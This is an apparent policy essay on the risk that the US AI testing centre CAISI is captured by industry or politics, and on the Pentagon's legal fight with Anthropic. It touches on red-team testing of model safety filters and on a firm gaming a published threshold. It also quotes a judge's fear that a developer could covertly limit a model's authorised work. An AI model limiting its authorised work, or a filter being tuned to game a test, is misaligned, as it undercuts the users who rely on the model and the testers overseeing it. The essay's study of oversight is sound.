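CAISI's budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If an expert costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that pays for 33 people and leaves nothing for computing. A small budget doesn't mean CAISI has been captured, and Congress may simply have neglected it, but an underfunded agency needs more help from the companies it tests. According to ABC News, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which doesn't fit the idea that the industry is keeping its overseer short of money. But OpenAI has its own interest in this, since it wants a national framework built around CAISI.

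The centre's leadership has changed quickly. Collin Burns, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Anthropic, led it for four days in April. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. Quartz (2026), citing Axios, wrote that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head within weeks and that Fall was never meant to stay long. In November the permanent post was still vacant.

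Accounts of Burns's departure differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department chose Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities to join, and that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), cited anonymous sources in reporting that the White House forced him out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration in court. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, later wrote to the commerce secretary that many people believed the same thing, but he gave no proof of his own in the letter's opening (Khanna, 2026).

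Burns had worked at two of the companies that CAISI tests, but the reported objection concerned only Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. A rule against judging a former employer would have been a sensible precaution, and it would have applied to both companies. Keeping him away from Anthropic's models would have dealt with the conflict of interest without the centre losing its director.

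CAISI's reporting line also changed. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions about AI. In November, the Associated Press described an informal arrangement.

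Critics fear that the White House will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that someone could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. That would combine both kinds of capture, because political leaders would steer the centre's work in ways that benefit companies.

Defenders of placing the centre close to the president say it could bring prominence and perhaps money, though these benefits are still hypothetical. At the New York Fed, examiners' warnings were weakened as they passed up through layers of managers, and a tester who reports directly to the president's advisers has fewer layers to get through. The administration has also shown that it will hold back a model when it is worried enough. But the same direct contact lets an adviser phone a tester before the report is finished.

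There is no public evidence that anyone altered a CAISI finding, pressed a tester to change one or told the centre to spare a company. CAISI has stopped issuing public reports, however, and in June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House about reports that someone had ordered the halt. The halt could be a shift away from the public interest, but there is no sign that the companies asked for it, so it does not meet Carpenter's test for industry capture. The case for political capture is somewhat stronger because of Burns, though no finding is known to have changed as a result. The evidence therefore does not establish that anyone has captured CAISI, but without public reports outsiders would probably not notice if someone did. CAISI is still badly exposed to capture, which is a good reason to protect it.

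### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While CAISI was testing Anthropic's models for dangers, the Pentagon was pressing the company to drop limits on their use. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

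Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to threats such as spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, and ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic said it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The company also pointed out that the department was contradicting itself by wanting to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it.

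The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one designation. MeriTalk reported that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it due process, but that the department could still lawfully choose another supplier. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from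 defence work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

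The Pentagon has a serious argument that an army can't easily plan around a tool whose maker may object to a lawful order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao also stressed how unpredictable AI models are at the hearing in May. These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to stop every defence contractor from using Claude in its work for the department. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while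 Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

The dispute does not prove that anyone captured the oversight of Anthropic. The Pentagon acted as a customer, and it objected to the company's terms of use, not to a safety test. CAISI kept its testing agreement with Anthropic in May, two months after the designation, which suggests that one relationship can survive without the other. The Commerce Department imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models, citing the models' hacking abilities, and no public evidence ties those controls to the Pentagon's complaint.

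Still, every other developer could see the possible consequences of refusing, and may now tell government testers less. The appeals court's reasoning could make this worse if later courts read it broadly. Larkfield's hacking filter is also a design choice that stops a model from doing something some customers want. A company might strengthen such a filter on CAISI's advice and then find that the Pentagon treats its ability to make such changes as a risk.

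### Warning signs and safeguards

Outsiders can rarely prove capture, so it is more practical to watch for conditions that make it likely and to agree on protections in advance.

| Warning sign | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agency borrows staff, computing or tests from the companies because it can't afford its own | Funding that a law secures for several years | Legislators find it harder to cut a wasteful agency |
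| Directors leave within months, or soon after an unwelcome finding | A fixed term, with written reasons for any dismissal | A poor director is harder to replace |
| Similar test results lead to different treatment | Published criteria for delaying or restricting a model | Companies may aim to stay just inside the limit |
| Testers judge a company that they recently left or hope to join | Recusal and a waiting period between jobs | Fewer experts are available |
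| Conclusions grow milder between drafts without new evidence | A right for staff to record a dissent and send it to an outside body | Slower reports and more risk of leaks |
| Nobody outside the agency can check its conclusions | A second overseer with its own access | Duplicate work, and another target for spies |

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Fall, for example, may well have planned to leave after a few months. But several together deserve an inquiry, especially if they follow a quarrel or a bad test result.

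Matching Britain's spending would cost about $80 million a year, or $70 million more than CAISI gets now. A levy of $14 million on each of the five developers with testing agreements could raise the difference. New York's new office will similarly charge the large developers it oversees. The law should fix the amount, because a company that could reduce its payment after a harsh report would have a new way to influence the agency. Congress could instead pay for the increase out of taxes, but the money would then depend on each year's budget negotiations.

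Fixed terms offer limited protection because American presidents have broad power to dismiss executive officials. Even a legal duty to explain a dismissal may not stop them. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without giving either. A fixed term for CAISI's director would make a dismissal like Burns's more embarrassing and easier to challenge, but would not rule it out.

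The agency could publish a simple rule, such as recommending that a company delay a release whenever an expert gets past its filter in under 40 hours. Anyone reading even a short test record could then see whether the agency treated two companies the same way. A company might tune its filter to last 41 hours, so the agency should keep the exact test tasks secret and change them often.

Recusal leaves an agency with more testers than a ban on hiring from industry does. Suppose an agency has 40 testers, including six from each of five developers. If nobody may test a former employer's models, the agency still has 34 people for any given model. If it had refused to hire from those companies, it would have ten. Waiting periods after government service hurt recruitment more than recusal does, because a good engineer may not take a job that blocks the next one. The government could make them easier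 to accept by paying part of a departing tester's salary for six months. The same rules should cover political officials who own shares in a developer or expect to work for one.

NRC employees can use a formal procedure to disagree with a technical decision in writing and have a panel review the disagreement. CAISI could do the same and attach dissents to its reports. If a dissent contains secrets, the tester could send it to the inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress. Such a procedure would have been useful at the FAA, where managers overruled specialists in favour of Boeing. Some dissents will be wrong or self-interested, and a 30-day test leaves little time to review them. Dissents should therefore go on record without stopping the report.

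A second overseer protects against political capture only if it doesn't answer to the same people as the first. The UK AI Security Institute, an embedded assessor or a congressional watchdog could fill this role, but another White House office could not. Ayres and Braithwaite's public-interest group would also qualify, and it would have the right to see what the regulator sees. The second overseer also needs its own right of access, because the White House was reportedly able to interrupt the British testing with a request to the companies. If both overseers test at once, Larkfield has to protect two copies of an unreleased model.

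CAISI's director could introduce published criteria, recusal and recorded dissents without a statute, though a superior could block them. Secure funding and a protected term need Congress. The partnership agreement could also keep the government's roles separate by providing that officials won't use test access or test results as leverage in a contract dispute, and that a developer won't withhold a model from testers because of one. The agreement would need an exception for serious dangers, so that CAISI could warn the Pentagon if it found a way to hijack a model the Pentagon was about to buy.
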